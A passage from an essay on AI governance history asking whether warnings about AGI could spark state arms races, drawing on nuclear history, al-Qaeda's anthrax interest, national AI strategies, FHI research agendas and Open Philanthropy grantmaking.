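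The commission did not produce a bomb programme either. In February 1941 the physicist Viktor Maslov made a last appeal for one in his *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (Maslov, 1941), but leading Moscow scientists were against the idea and the appeal failed. Even after Stalin approved a small project in late 1942 or early 1943, the physicist in charge, Igor Kurchatov, had to plead with the head of the secret police for more support. The crash programme came only after Hiroshima. Physics Today's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry* recounts that Stalin set up a special committee on 20 August 1945, two weeks after the bombing. Soviet officials had heard about the bomb for six years from a newspaper, their own physicists and spies, but its use led them to spend without limit.

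### Al-Qaeda takes a hint

The best evidence for an attention hazard comes from a terrorist group rather than a state. A journalist in Kabul bought two computers that had belonged to al-Qaeda's military chief, and one held a message that Ayman al-Zawahiri had sent him on 15 April 1999. Al-Zawahiri, who had been reading about biological weapons, wrote that al-Qaeda had learned of them only because "the enemy drew our attention to them" by constantly worrying that anyone could make them from easily available materials. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* quotes the message at length. Within a month, the two men had started a programme with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000.

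Al-Zawahiri may have had William Cohen's warning in mind. In November 1997 Cohen, the American defence secretary, held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the people there.

Al-Zawahiri's reading list included books on germ warfare and articles from well-known scientific journals, all of which he could have found without Cohen. By his own account, the alarm gave him the idea of looking and the belief that these weapons would be cheap and easy to make. This is almost exactly the mechanism Bostrom described.

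Al-Qaeda was probably already seeking weapons of mass destruction when the warnings steered it towards one kind. George Tenet, a former head of the CIA, dated its interest in such weapons to 1995, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway. The structure al-Qaeda set up in the early 1990s included a committee for these weapons, and Osama bin Laden called acquiring them a religious duty in 1998. The Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Qaeda's WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan* suggests that frustration with a stalled nuclear effort may also have played a part.

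Biological weapons also proved hard for al-Qaeda to make. The first microbiologist it hired failed to get a dangerous strain of anthrax and complained about money. Al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000, and his replacement had to abandon the laboratory when American forces arrived in 2001. A state that followed up a hint about AGI would have far more money and expertise, so it would be less likely to fail in this way, but also less likely to need the hint.

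### Racing against nobody

A warning about AGI need not mention rivals or claim that another country is ahead. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, two researchers at Cambridge, argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of rivals being ahead is dangerous in itself. They separated three risks. Describing AI as a race could make it harder to think carefully about safety and to consult the people affected, even if nobody raced. It could also help start a race by making competitors fear that they were falling behind. A race itself could lead developers to skimp on safety or even cause conflict between rivals, whoever was winning.

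This supports part of the case for silence but also complicates it, because telling a minister that warnings about AGI may start an arms race also introduces the idea of an arms race. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh proposed presenting AI as a shared project for the common good and giving researchers a role in challenging the race story, but they did not ask researchers to stay away from governments.

Their paper argues about what language might do, without measuring its actual effects. They also accepted that the talk partly reflected real changes, such as competition for talented researchers and China's announced ambitions. Better metaphors won't do much if states talk about a race because they are in one, but the choice of words could matter a good deal if some states are unsure whether they are.

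In a 2022 essay, *Are you really in a race?*, Haydn Belfield, another Cambridge researcher, examined two cases in which clever, well-meaning people were wrongly sure they were in a race. Szilard and his colleagues pressed for an American bomb because they feared a German one, but Germany decided in 1942 not to attempt a full-scale programme. Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, worked on nuclear strategy during the missile scare of the late 1950s and learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union was far behind. Belfield argued that each sprint mainly sped up a dangerous technology. He advised people to find out whether they were really in a race, to be wary when others stress secrecy, and not to give up their influence as experts too easily.

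The first mistake was easier to avoid in 1944 than in 1939. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom called the fear of a German bomb reasonable given what was known when the Manhattan Project began. He also reported the physicist Richard Feynman's view that his moral failure came later, when he did not reconsider his part in the work once it was clear that Germany could be beaten without the bomb.

A country that rushes to build a weapon when nobody is competing with it may start a real race afterwards. Bostrom noted that a country with a commanding lead can harm itself by developing the next weapon early, since a bigger technological gap may cause secrets to leak faster. The history of the atomic bomb fits this fairly well. The physicist Klaus Fuchs, who worked at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, and the Soviet team followed the American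 approach and tested its own in 1949.

Belfield's cases don't show that talking about a technology starts a race. German officials knew about fission and had physicists working on it, but chose not to race. The Americans misjudged their rivals' intentions, and better intelligence would have done more to correct that than keeping them ignorant of the physics.

### What governments said they were doing

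Between 2017 and 2021, several governments announced that AI mattered to national power. They hardly mentioned AGI among their reasons, though one would expect them to have done so if warnings about AGI had prompted the announcements.

China's State Council published its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* in July 2017. The council called AI a new focus of international competition and a new engine of economic growth, and noted that the major developed countries already treated it as a strategy for competitiveness and national security. It also hoped AI would help with an ageing population and environmental problems. It wanted China to be the world's leading centre for AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than a trillion yuan. The plan lists general AI, including mathematical models for it, among its topics for basic research, but its targets are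 industrial. The risks the council named were things like lost jobs, invasions of privacy and legal difficulties, although it did want AI to be safe and controllable.

On 1 September 2017 Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren that whoever led in AI would become "the ruler of the world". The remark was very close to the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, and people who feared a race quoted it constantly, although Putin did not mention AGI. He also said that he would not want anyone to have a monopoly, and that Russia would share its knowledge of AI as it shared its nuclear technology. His government did not adopt a national AI strategy until October 2019, but the remark led to more talk of a race much sooner. Three days after Putin spoke, Elon Musk wrote on Twitter that national competition over AI was the most likely cause of a third world war.

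The US Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, was vice-chair. It began work in 2019 and delivered its final report in March 2021. Schmidt and Work wrote that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". The commissioners wanted much more public money for research, armed forces ready to use AI by 2025, and a two-generation lead over China in chipmaking. They also wanted the United States, Russia and China to affirm that only people could authorise the use of nuclear weapons. They based their case on systems that existed or seemed within reach, and AGI was peripheral to it.

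American officials had considered the warnings and set them aside. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which the White House published in October 2016, discussed superintelligent machines, agreed with the experts who thought general AI was at least decades away, and concluded that the long-term worry should have little effect on current policy. Officials did not start a race to build AGI or do much to make it safe.

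By 2021, the two largest powers were competing over AI. Each cited the other's efforts, and neither had given AGI as its reason. Governments can respond to a rival's AI programme without having noticed AGI, so a race could have started even if the people concerned about AGI had kept quiet about it.

### Telling the explanations apart

The most popular explanation for China's plan is AlphaGo. The program, built by Britain's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in March 2016 and the Chinese champion Ke Jie in May 2017, two months before the plan appeared. When the plan came out, Paul Mozur of the *New York Times* reported that two professors who had advised the Chinese government on AI said Lee's defeat had made a profound impression on politicians. The investor Kai-Fu Lee called AlphaGo China's Sputnik moment. Bostrom had expected the opinions of eminent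 scientists to alert the security services, but a televised Go match seems to have had more influence.

AlphaGo can't be the whole explanation. China's State Council had included AI in its plans for the internet economy in July 2015, eight months before the match with Lee. Commercial progress could explain that, as well as why Canada, which was not seeking dominance, announced one of the first national AI strategies in March 2017. The Canadian government put up C$125 million, largely to keep talented researchers in the country. Great-power rivalry better explains why the American defence department was looking to robotics and autonomous systems for an advantage over China and Russia from 2014, before AlphaGo had won a match.

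Dates alone can't separate these explanations from the effect of warnings, because they all overlapped in time. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014 and in Chinese translation the following year, so Chinese officials could have read about decisive strategic advantages well before they wrote their plan. A warning might also have raised the prestige of AI among officials who never mentioned AGI, much as talk of anthrax seems to have made al-Qaeda more interested in biological weapons generally. Public documents are also a poor guide to what government officials say in private.

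Better evidence would come from how the plans were made. If warnings had an important effect, early drafts and advisers' recollections should mention Bostrom or an intelligence explosion, and officials who had read about AGI should have wanted money and secrecy sooner than colleagues who had not. If AlphaGo was decisive, funding requests should have jumped in spring 2016. If the motive was commercial, budgets should have followed industry and talent, including in countries with no military ambitions. If the motive was rivalry, officials should have reacted mainly to intelligence about foreign programmes, as Stalin did.

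Comparing countries would also help show whether hearing about AGI is enough to start a race. Britain had FHI in Oxford and DeepMind in London, so its officials had unusually good opportunities to hear about AGI. If that were enough, Britain should have been among the first to race. Its main AI policy of those years, the sector deal of April 2018, was mostly about skills, investment and growth. But Britain is only one country, and because it is medium-sized, it may have thought it could not win. DeepMind also complicates the comparison, because it had set out to build general intelligence and its founder Demis Hassabis had spoken at FHI's conference in 2011. If DeepMind's AlphaGo did draw the Chinese government's attention to AI, then someone who took AGI seriously did help to alert a great power, by building something impressive.

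## Military control and race dynamics in the Future of Humanity Institute's governance work

AI companies can draw a government's attention by building something impressive, and publishing their methods can help rivals catch up. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) examined the effects of publishing. OpenAI, then a new laboratory, had made openness part of its brand, and Elon Musk, one of its founders, had argued that the best defence against misuse of AI was to give it to as many people as possible. Bostrom accepted that sharing would make it harder for a small group to keep the benefits to itself, but thought that sharing the wrong things would also narrow the gap between competitors in the race.

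### What a laboratory can safely publish

Bostrom expected more teams to stay near the front if they all had the same algorithms and source code, because they would then differ mainly in data and computing power. A leader that paused would risk being overtaken. Suppose developers can install the last part of a control system only when the rest of the AI is finished, and need six months to build and test it. A team a year ahead can do this and still finish first, but a team one month ahead has to choose between safety and winning. A close race also discourages safety measures that make the AI itself less effective. Bostrom's example was a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one.

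The more competitors there are, the more likely one of them is reckless. If each team has an independent 10 per cent chance of being willing to go ahead without safeguards, the chance that at least one is willing is 27 per cent with three teams and 88 per cent with twenty. Larger groups also find it harder to agree to hold back.

Bostrom did not object to publishing safety methods, provided they didn't reveal too much else. He also generally welcomed openness about a project's goals and who controls it, because competitors who expect to gain from a rival's success have less reason to cut corners. He was less sure about disclosing what an AI can do. Disclosure would help outsiders prepare, but in a note he cited the 2013 race model as a reason to think it might make the race worse.

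Anything a laboratory publishes decades before superintelligence will probably have spread by the final stage anyway, so a project could start open and close later without narrowing its eventual lead. But a laboratory that can close whenever it likes has not really committed to sharing, which was Musk's reason for openness.

Bostrom also considered how publishing affects the chance of a government takeover. If a company reveals its AI's capabilities, officials can see when and where they need to step in. If it publishes its science and code, the work spreads to more places, some of them abroad, leaving less for any one government to seize. A person who fears both a race and a takeover therefore faces a tradeoff, because publishing the science makes the race closer and secrecy keeps the most valuable knowledge in a few buildings that a government can take over.

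Secrecy also favours big projects. In a simple model, Bostrom supposed that building an AI takes several key ideas, and that each researcher has the same chance per year of finding each one. If a lone researcher has about a 10 per cent chance of finding a given idea in the time available, a team of ten has about a 63 per cent chance. When the AI needs only one more idea, the team is less than seven times as likely to succeed. When it needs five and nobody publishes, the team has about a 10 per cent chance of finding them all, and the lone researcher has less than one chance in 100,000. A national programme would be one of the largest teams, so it would benefit from secrecy. But governments could also benefit from openness, because once everyone has the algorithms, the lead depends on computing power, and governments can control computers more easily than ideas. Bostrom concluded that the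 effect on existing powers depends on whether hardware or software is the bottleneck.

He thought that whether a government takeover would be bad might depend on who would otherwise control advanced AI, and tentatively judged that giving a wide range of actors more foresight would do more good than harm. This counts against keeping governments uninformed, although he was discussing what developers disclose about their projects, not whether to warn officials about AGI. He noted that some people would prefer to inform only selected audiences. He did not take a side between technocrats, who might fear a public quarrel like the European one over genetically modified crops, and supporters of direct democracy, who would not want programmers, executives and government insiders to decide such questions among themselves.

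### Policy for a world with superintelligence

Bostrom dealt with governments more directly in a chapter on public policy written with Dafoe and Carrick Flynn, whose first version dates from 2016. They assumed that superintelligence might arrive this century and considered how that should change a person's policy views, whatever those views were. For example, someone who cares a little about economic equality and someone who cares a lot might both have reason to care more. They called this a "vector field" approach because it gives a direction of change from many starting points instead of one correct policy.

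Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute treated an AI race as a coordination failure, and feared others. For example, superintelligence might invent a weapon so cheap that almost anyone could use it to destroy humanity. Preventing that could require surveillance and restraint on a scale governments have never agreed to.

Their answer was "conditional stabilization". If the world is heading for catastrophe because governments can't cooperate, someone must be able to prevent the catastrophe in time. That might mean a single authority able to settle disputes worldwide, intensive global surveillance, or strict limits on dangerous scientific knowledge. They added that it could be worth preferring a path that gives some actor a decisive strategic advantage, to be used only if necessary.

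This recommendation is awkward for anyone worried about a race, because the possibility of such an advantage is a large part of why states would race. A government that learns that one country may need overwhelming power to save the world will probably conclude that it should be that country. The paper did not specify which actor this would be. It also warned that automated security could let a regime survive without the support of its public or its elites, so the surveillance that might prevent a catastrophe could also keep a dictator in power.

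They wanted governments to be able to act quickly. They thought superintelligence might require global rules much sooner than states could negotiate and ratify a treaty, which usually takes years, unless someone could slow the technology down. But they also feared that hurried governments would pass bad laws, and that good laws might be out of date by the time they took effect.

Acting quickly does little good if officials don't understand the subject. Bostrom and colleagues argued that decision-makers who can't follow a technical argument are at a disadvantage when accredited experts give them conflicting advice. They wanted whoever governs the transition to understand the technology and be humble enough to abandon a mistaken plan. Officials would probably struggle to gain this understanding if everyone who had thought about superintelligence avoided them until it was nearly finished.

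The chapter also describes an inexpensive way to make losing a race less frightening, which is to promise everyone a share of the wealth. If the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, 5 per cent of its output would pay everyone on Earth $40,000 a year. Bostrom, one of the chapter's co-authors, had made much the same case for sharing in *Superintelligence*. Such a promise would not reassure a state that fears conquest more than poverty.

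The chapter does not mention nationalisation or intelligence agencies, which Bostrom had discussed at length in *Superintelligence*. He and his co-authors described the qualities that good policy should have and left concrete proposals to later research.

### State control in the 2018 agenda

AlphaGo's victory brought Dafoe into this work. He was then a political scientist at Yale who studied the causes of war and planned to turn to AI once he had tenure. He used to reassure friends that there was still time, because machines were worse than people at Go. He told Wiblin and Harris that after AlphaGo he realised he couldn't wait, and contacted Bostrom. By the time of the interview he was leading the Centre for the Governance of AI, a group of almost a dozen people at FHI.

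His research agenda consists mostly of questions, so it is better evidence of what the group thought worth studying than of what it believed. It opens with a scenario in which a leading laboratory expects that a big push would let it develop superhuman abilities within six to 24 months. These abilities might include breaking into computer systems, interpreting intelligence images, persuading people and planning strategy. Military and intelligence agencies would want most of them even if the system fell well short of AGI.

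Dafoe thought a state might try to control, close and securitize AI research if it came to see general AI as a critical military or economic asset. Control means power over what companies do, and Dafoe wanted to know which legal tools a government could use to get it. Closing means keeping research, or assets such as computing power, from others.

In 2018, basic AI research was mostly open. Researchers wanted recognition for their results, and scientific culture encouraged them to publish. Companies kept some work private, but most of it applied known techniques. Dafoe thought research could become less open if people came to see AI as a military or economic asset, or as catastrophically dangerous.

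Warning governments about the danger of AGI instead of its power might make them less eager to race, but it might still lead to secrecy and state control. Officials who believe a technology could cause a catastrophe have a good reason to restrict it, and may hand the job to the security services.

Dafoe saw reduced openness as potentially useful as well as threatening. He wrote that if a race is likely, and a close race is more dangerous than one with a clear leader, it would "arguably be preferable" for the leaders to stop their capabilities from spreading. This turns Bostrom's argument about openness into possible advice. Dafoe also asked when the state would get involved and when it should. The second question makes sense only if state involvement might sometimes be good.

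He also asked how likely securitization was to happen before AI became transformative, how companies would react to pressure from their own governments, and what they could do about it. He asked what part researchers would play and what they could learn from earlier attempts to close a technology. He didn't estimate a probability or say which companies would resist.

A state could do harm with AI even if it had no rival. Dafoe listed "robust totalitarianism" as a catastrophic risk alongside war between great powers and AI that does not share human values. Dictators need soldiers willing to fire on their own people, and autonomous weapons could remove that check on their power. So a treaty that ended an international race could still leave each government with dangerous power over its own citizens.

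A government can also get involved without believing in AGI. Dafoe described countries building up their own AI companies, partly because they feared missing out on the profits. He expected economic motives to matter most until AI offered a strategic military benefit, after which security concerns would dominate, or at least strongly shape, economic decisions. A finance ministry that supports a national AI company for commercial reasons may therefore help build something that the defence ministry later wants.

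### Starting a race and stopping one

In a 2017 talk at EA Global, an effective altruism conference in Boston, Dafoe passed on a conjecture that making an AI do what its builders want may not be very hard if they have enough time to test the finished system, as pharmaceutical companies test a drug, but may be almost impossible without that time. If so, the main harm of a race is that it takes away the time for testing, and politics may matter as much as computer science.

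The moderator thought this too optimistic because philosophers have argued about the good life for thousands of years. Dafoe replied that the conjecture was only about whether one person who knows what they want could build a machine to pursue it, not whether people can agree on what to want. The conjecture depends on tests being able to reveal the fault. Yudkowsky's AI that makes people smile passes every test until it becomes powerful, so extra months of the same tests would not expose it.

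In the agenda, Dafoe wrote that great caution before deploying powerful systems may be close to both necessary and sufficient for safety. He asked how confident the leader in a race could be that it was ahead, whether closing its research would keep it there, and what would change if the leader were a state. Even the idea that close races are the most dangerous was uncertain. In a footnote he cited a model by the economist Johannes Hörner in which competition is most intense when the competitors are far apart.

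Dafoe asked what could start or escalate a race, the question closest to the fear that discouraged talk of AGI. He suggested "Sputnik moments" for the public and an "Einstein-Szilard letter" for leaders. He thus considered it possible that a well-meant warning from scientists could set off a race, and he pointed readers to Katja Grace's study of Szilard. But he left the question open, and Grace had doubted that the letter did much to speed up the American bomb. He thought AlphaGo was the closest the public had come to a Sputnik moment, mainly in China, Japan, South Korea and other places where people esteem Go.

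He had more to say about how to avoid a race or end one. States can rely on unwritten norms, informal agreements, treaties or permanent institutions. Norms need no negotiation but tend to be crude. Treaties can specify what each side must do, though they require more cooperation in the first place. Dafoe suggested that cooperation on transformative AI would be more likely if:

1. both sides see a lot to gain from an agreement, or a lot to lose without one;
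2. they otherwise trust each other;
3. they agree on what compliance means, which is easier if the terms are simple;
4. each can check quickly and publicly that the other is complying;
5. neither would be in much danger if the other cheated;
6. neither has much to gain from cheating.

Dafoe thought AI compared badly with other fields on the last four, but might do better on the first if states came to see racing as an existential risk and cooperation as hugely beneficial. On the second, he thought China and the West got along fairly well compared with the rivals in earlier arms races. That was optimistic even then, since he mentioned the American trade war with China in the same document. He hoped new technical methods could make compliance easier to check and cheating less dangerous.

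The first condition supports telling governments about the danger. States can't see an existential risk in racing unless someone persuades them it exists, and Dafoe's own comparison suggests that recognizing this risk is one of the few things that might make AI easier to control than other technologies. An argument for silence would have to rest on officials being likely to act on what they hear about AGI's power before they believe the warnings about its danger. Dafoe did not make that argument, but the Einstein-Szilard question allows for it.

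Dafoe also considered four models for an international agency, from weakest to strongest. The weakest would set safety standards, which he thought almost certainly feasible and worth pursuing. A stronger agency would also check compliance and authorise states to punish violators, somewhat like the World Trade Organization. The next could enforce the rules itself. The strongest would have a monopoly on building the most dangerous AI, which the great powers could not override. Dafoe took this last model from the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, the American proposal that inspired the Baruch Plan.

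He told Wiblin and Harris that the world had come close to strong international control of nuclear technology in the 1940s, and he largely blamed Stalin for the failure. A failure caused mainly by one dictator does not show that such control is impossible. But AI is harder to control than nuclear technology. Nuclear energy was useful but not essential, whereas AI could improve every part of the economy, so countries have much more to lose by giving it up. Inspectors could also watch for steps in nuclear production that a country would take only if it was considering a bomb, but developers can often put an AI system built for a harmless task to a dangerous use.

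If no agency proved possible, Dafoe wondered whether a coalition could become strong enough to end the race, or whether one or more of the competitors could "stabilize" the world without risking catastrophe. These options are close to those in the chapter he wrote with Bostrom and Flynn, and they have the same drawback, which is that a country has a strong reason to race if it expects a rival to impose stability.

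### Advising governments and talking about races

Although Dafoe was concerned about military control, he published the agenda online, wrote it for policymakers as well as scholars and donors, and asked what advice researchers could give to governments. He did not recommend silence in its introduction or its discussions of politics and security. In the abstract, he wrote that "Leaders of governments and firms are asking for policy guidance" while scholars were paying almost no attention to the AI revolution, and he concluded that research was urgent.

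If leaders were already asking about AI, staying silent could not keep it from their notice. But their questions may have been about jobs, privacy and self-driving cars, and Dafoe didn't say that they wanted advice about superintelligence. In his Boston talk, he expected many people in government to dismiss superintelligence. He recalled an interview in which Barack Obama, asked whether it worried him, hesitated, then said his advisers did not consider it pressing. Researchers advising governments about AI in general would therefore still have to decide whether to bring up AGI.

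He told the audience that governments would probably get more involved in AI at some point, which made their involvement "a site for study and for intervention". He wanted people to work on policy engagement, outreach and media strategy. He said that even an ideal plan for governing AI might fail if the people with the power to carry it out rejected it, so its designers had to work with them. When asked about stopping AI altogether, he said this would mean giving up benefits such as a cure for Alzheimer's disease and was also politically infeasible.

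Dafoe was more cautious about the word "race". He told Wiblin and Harris that some of the talk about an AI arms race was inaccurate, since it referred to a race for talent or to ordinary rivalry between companies. He also said that people should be careful even when they discuss the possibility of a military arms race, because "the mere talking about it can increase the probability that it takes place". His example was Putin's remark about AI and ruling the world. He described the remark as off-the-cuff, and it did not come from a Russian military report or an official statement of foreign policy, yet serious thinkers about national security took notice.

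Dafoe offered a statement by DeepMind's Demis Hassabis as a better model. Hassabis had called for coordination to avoid a "harmful race to the finish" in which developers cut corners on safety, and had added that this would be especially hard with national governments. Dafoe thought the statement described the difficulty without frightening other countries' security officials. Unlike Putin, who had described a prize for the winner, Hassabis described a danger that competitors would have to deal with together. Since Hassabis mentioned both a race and governments, Dafoe's advice must have been about how to raise these subjects, not whether to raise them. He did not always follow it. When he quoted Hassabis in Boston, he added that the race was between countries as well as companies.

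In the same interview he pointed out that existing AI, combined with better sensors, might reveal the positions of most missile submarines, which would interest a defence ministry even without superintelligence. Countries rely on those submarines to retaliate after a nuclear attack, so a government that thought it could find them all might be tempted to strike first, or fear that its enemy would. A researcher could discuss this with officials without mentioning AGI, but would still be telling them that AI had great military importance.

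Dafoe's group had published few recommendations of its own by then. He said they had some ideas for policy but needed much more work before they were ready to "share them and advocate for them". Building a research community and speaking at events, he said, left too little time for research. An outsider who noticed how few proposals FHI was making to governments could easily have attributed this to fear of an arms race.

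## What Open Philanthropy feared from government attention

Open Philanthropy helped pay for Dafoe's research, so its fears about governments could affect what he and others did. In July 2017 it gave Yale $299,320 for his work on the global politics of advanced AI, enough to hire two full-time research assistants, according to Good Ventures' *Yale University — Research on the Global Politics of AI*. By then its staff had been writing for two years about the harm that government attention might do, and they wrote most about bad regulation.

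### The 2015 investigation

In August 2015, Karnofsky's team published a "shallow" investigation of AI risk, a brief look meant to help them decide whether to study the subject further. They accepted that funding research in the field could lead to unwarranted or premature regulation, and thought people understood the risks and policy options too poorly for anyone to advocate regulation yet. But they guessed their money would make bad regulation less likely on balance.

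Open Philanthropy reasoned that governments might regulate AI whatever funders did, and that careful study would either improve the rules or show that they weren't needed. It considered technical research especially unlikely to provoke regulation. Such research could draw attention to safety problems, but officials might feel less need to step in if they saw computer scientists taking those problems seriously. That is a guess about how officials think, and they could just as easily take the scientists' concern as a reason for the government to worry too.

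The team discussed military uses of AI separately. An advanced system might greatly improve a country's military planning, or even automate it. If one nation expected another to get such a system, relations between nuclear powers could become unstable before anyone had built one. Dario Amodei, an adviser to the team who then worked at the Silicon Valley laboratory of the Chinese company Baidu, suggested that this might be one of the most serious and least studied risks of advanced AI.

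Amodei's point resembles the race worry, because the harm begins with what one state believes about another. But Karnofsky's team did not suggest that researchers or funders would create that belief by talking. They also believed that MIRI and FHI had not made this kind of danger a major focus. Bostrom had written at length about states in *Superintelligence* the year before, so this was at most a judgment about emphasis. Still, the team probably would not have written it if people from MIRI and FHI had kept warning them about military attention.

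The team left open what policy research or advocacy could do about weaponised AI, and whether funders could copy methods from nuclear weapons policy. Open Philanthropy also helped fund a Future of Life Institute grant competition that invited proposals for AI policy centres and for short courses on AI for policymakers and journalists. This funding suggests that Open Philanthropy was not determined to keep officials from thinking about advanced AI.

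### Karnofsky on publicity

In its 2015 investigation, Open Philanthropy had counted on thoughtful attention to prevent premature regulation. Karnofsky was warier in May 2016, partly because anyone he paid to think and talk about the misuse of AI would need to keep their funding. That would give them an incentive to attract as much attention as possible to the subject, and so to bring on the regulation he feared.

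He wanted leading AI researchers to take charge of the work on safety, so losing the field's goodwill would have been a serious setback. Over the previous couple of months, his staff had asked to talk with 35 researchers they did not know well, and had talked with 25. They met fewer strong sceptics than they expected, although a few prominent people who might have been highly sceptical declined to talk. More researchers would probably have declined if the funder had been known for calling in regulators.

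Karnofsky mentioned racing in one sentence of his essay, in a passage on accidents, where he explained that some faults might appear only in complicated real-world situations and would take time to guard against. The institutions he imagined racing could include governments, but he did not discuss what would make them race.

He did fear what a state might do with AI. He thought the damage could be nearly limitless if authoritarians, terrorists or other people seeking power used it to develop enormously powerful technology. But this was a fear of misuse, which doesn't require an arms race, since a dictator can misuse a technology that no other country is trying to build.

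Towards the end, Karnofsky listed his six main reservations about the whole programme. Only one, his fear that careless publicity would lead to bad regulation, concerned governments. He wrote that inaccurate press coverage could also cause "other problems", and he may have had a race in mind, but regulation is the only problem he named there.

He was also not alarmed that governments had already shown some interest. He mentioned government funders who wanted to support work on AI risk but seemed to operate under heavy constraints, and treated this as one more sign that the field was short of money. Because he already considered government intervention a real risk, silence was no longer an option, and he was choosing between a poor public discussion and a better one.

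### Dewey on races

Daniel Dewey raised the worry about arms races in a 2017 talk. He compared AI to the new energy sources of the Industrial Revolution, which came to supply most of the power people used. He thought AI might likewise come to account for most of humanity's influence on the world. A change that large could shift power from some countries to others. He saw "a strong chance that as influential actors start noticing" this, there could be pre-emptive conflict, or arms races between governments or companies. He added that racing would make accidents more likely.

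This covers most of the chain, from officials noticing the technology to developers neglecting safety, but Dewey did not say that warnings from people like him would make officials notice. When someone in the audience asked about jobs, he wondered whether unemployment or autonomous weapons would make governments react dramatically to AI much sooner. He gave self-driving lorries as an American example and said Open Philanthropy would like to fund research on the question. If lorry drivers losing their jobs can make a government notice AI, researchers can't prevent that attention by keeping quiet.

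In the same part of the talk, Dewey said his colleagues were "interacting a lot with government groups, think tanks, companies" and people in technology policy. He stated the worry about a race more plainly than anyone else on the staff, but he gave no hint that it made him uneasy about this contact with governments. He did not say what his colleagues discussed with these groups, and AGI may not have come up.

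Another questioner asked how building a research field would help avoid an arms race. Dewey, who said he did not want to sound too confident, answered that nobody should make up a strategy in a panic at the last minute. He said people who had studied the problem full time could have detailed plans ready for coordination between rival groups. They could also work out in advance which groups, or which forms of government, would use AI more responsibly. Coordination plans would help prevent a race, but a judgment about who should lead could also help one side win it.

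He concluded that "we should develop these experts" because "we don't know what to do." He admitted that Open Philanthropy wasn't sure how to do that either. The work required knowledge of geopolitics, machine learning and the history of technology, and he knew of no academic field whose members had all three. He was also doubtful about slowing AI down, because he thought funders had no good way to do it and safety research needed fairly capable systems to work on.

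### Paying people to advise governments

Open Philanthropy was soon paying for advice to soldiers and officials. According to Good Ventures' *CNAS — Technological Risks and National Security*, it gave $260,000 in August 2017 to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, for work by Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy. Danzig was to finish a manuscript advising the American government on the risks of advanced technology, including AI. Open Philanthropy said the money would also pay for a workshop and about four speeches to military audiences.

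The result was *Technology Roulette*, a report for the national security community about losing control of advanced technology. Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security — Outreach on Technological Risk* dates a second grant, of $400,352, to September 2018. The grant let Danzig keep presenting his ideas to American officials and, as Open Philanthropy put it, spread them "to national security leaders abroad." Anyone guided by the fear of a race should have objected, because this meant discussing powerful technologies with security officials from several countries. But Danzig's subject was the danger of these technologies, so an official who heard him would have learned about their risks as well as their power.

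Other grants went to research. FHI planned to use its 2017 grant mostly for its reserves and new staff, according to Open Philanthropy (2017). Good Ventures describes a later, larger package for FHI that included a training programme and money to keep good people in biosecurity and Dafoe's group. The funder roughly estimated that only a minority of FHI's general funding went to AI governance.

Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* describes a grant of $55 million over five years, awarded in January 2019 to launch a think tank on emerging technologies and security. The grant was about 28 times the size of the 2017 grant to FHI. The centre was to give the government, the media and others nonpartisan technical analysis and advice, beginning with AI. *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank* (Muehlhauser 2019) announced the grant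 on 28 February. Luke Muehlhauser, who had spoken for MIRI in the 2013 conversation about its strategy, was by then a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy and had investigated this grant himself.

Jason Matheny, the centre's director, had run the American intelligence services' research agency and was a member of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. His founding team included a former CIA specialist in Chinese science and a former Pentagon cyber policy official. Open Philanthropy's decision to give the centre $55 million suggests that it did not fear security agencies learning about AI.

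When Open Philanthropy explained the grant, it cited arms races as a reason for making it. It agreed with Danzig that security officials too often equated technological superiority with security. Pursuing superiority alone could make accidents more likely and worsen what Danzig called emergent effects, which appear in a whole system but not in any of its parts. His example was the First World War, and Open Philanthropy's examples for AI were arms races and "use it or lose it" first strikes, in which a country attacks for fear of losing its weapons. Well-advised officials would be less likely to stumble into either. This reasoning assumes that officials were going to compete over AI anyway and did not understand the danger.

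Open Philanthropy worried that the centre might be too early to give useful advice, that Matheny might leave, and that heavy government involvement in AI, "and especially regulation", might be premature and harmful. "Heavy government involvement" could include a military AI programme, but Open Philanthropy spelled out only one consequence of the centre drawing attention to AI and security, which was premature regulation. It did not list the possibility that the centre might encourage a race. Yet the centre planned to assess technology in the countries that most interested American policymakers, and an accurate report that a rival is catching up can be a strong argument for going faster, even if it isn't meant as one.

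Open Philanthropy evidently remained satisfied, adding $8 million in January 2021 and another $38.9 million that August, which brought the total to nearly $102 million. It also funded work on rivalry itself. It gave $101,187 for a group of American, Russian, Chinese and European experts to look for confidence-building measures for military AI, which are steps states can take to avoid fighting through miscalculation. Another grant, of $67,000, was for planning research at Stanford on AI accidents under competition, according to the description reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Center for International Security and Cooperation — AI Accident Risk and Technology Competition*.

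### Not knowing which policies would help

Open Philanthropy had another reason for caution by December 2020, when Muehlhauser wrote in *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* that it was hard to know which policies would make a good outcome more likely. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the danger, or it might favour countries with lower safety standards and less interest in cooperation. Faster progress in AI might calm international politics by making everyone richer, or it might leave too little time for safety work. He called this "sign uncertainty", meaning doubt about whether achieving a goal would do good or harm.

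He gave an example of how a risk of harm reduces a grant's expected benefit. A $1 million grant has a 40 per cent chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing, so its expected benefit is 40 units, at $25,000 each. If it also has a 20 per cent chance of doing 100 units of harm, it is still twice as likely to do good as harm, but the expected benefit falls to 20 units and the cost of each doubles to $50,000.

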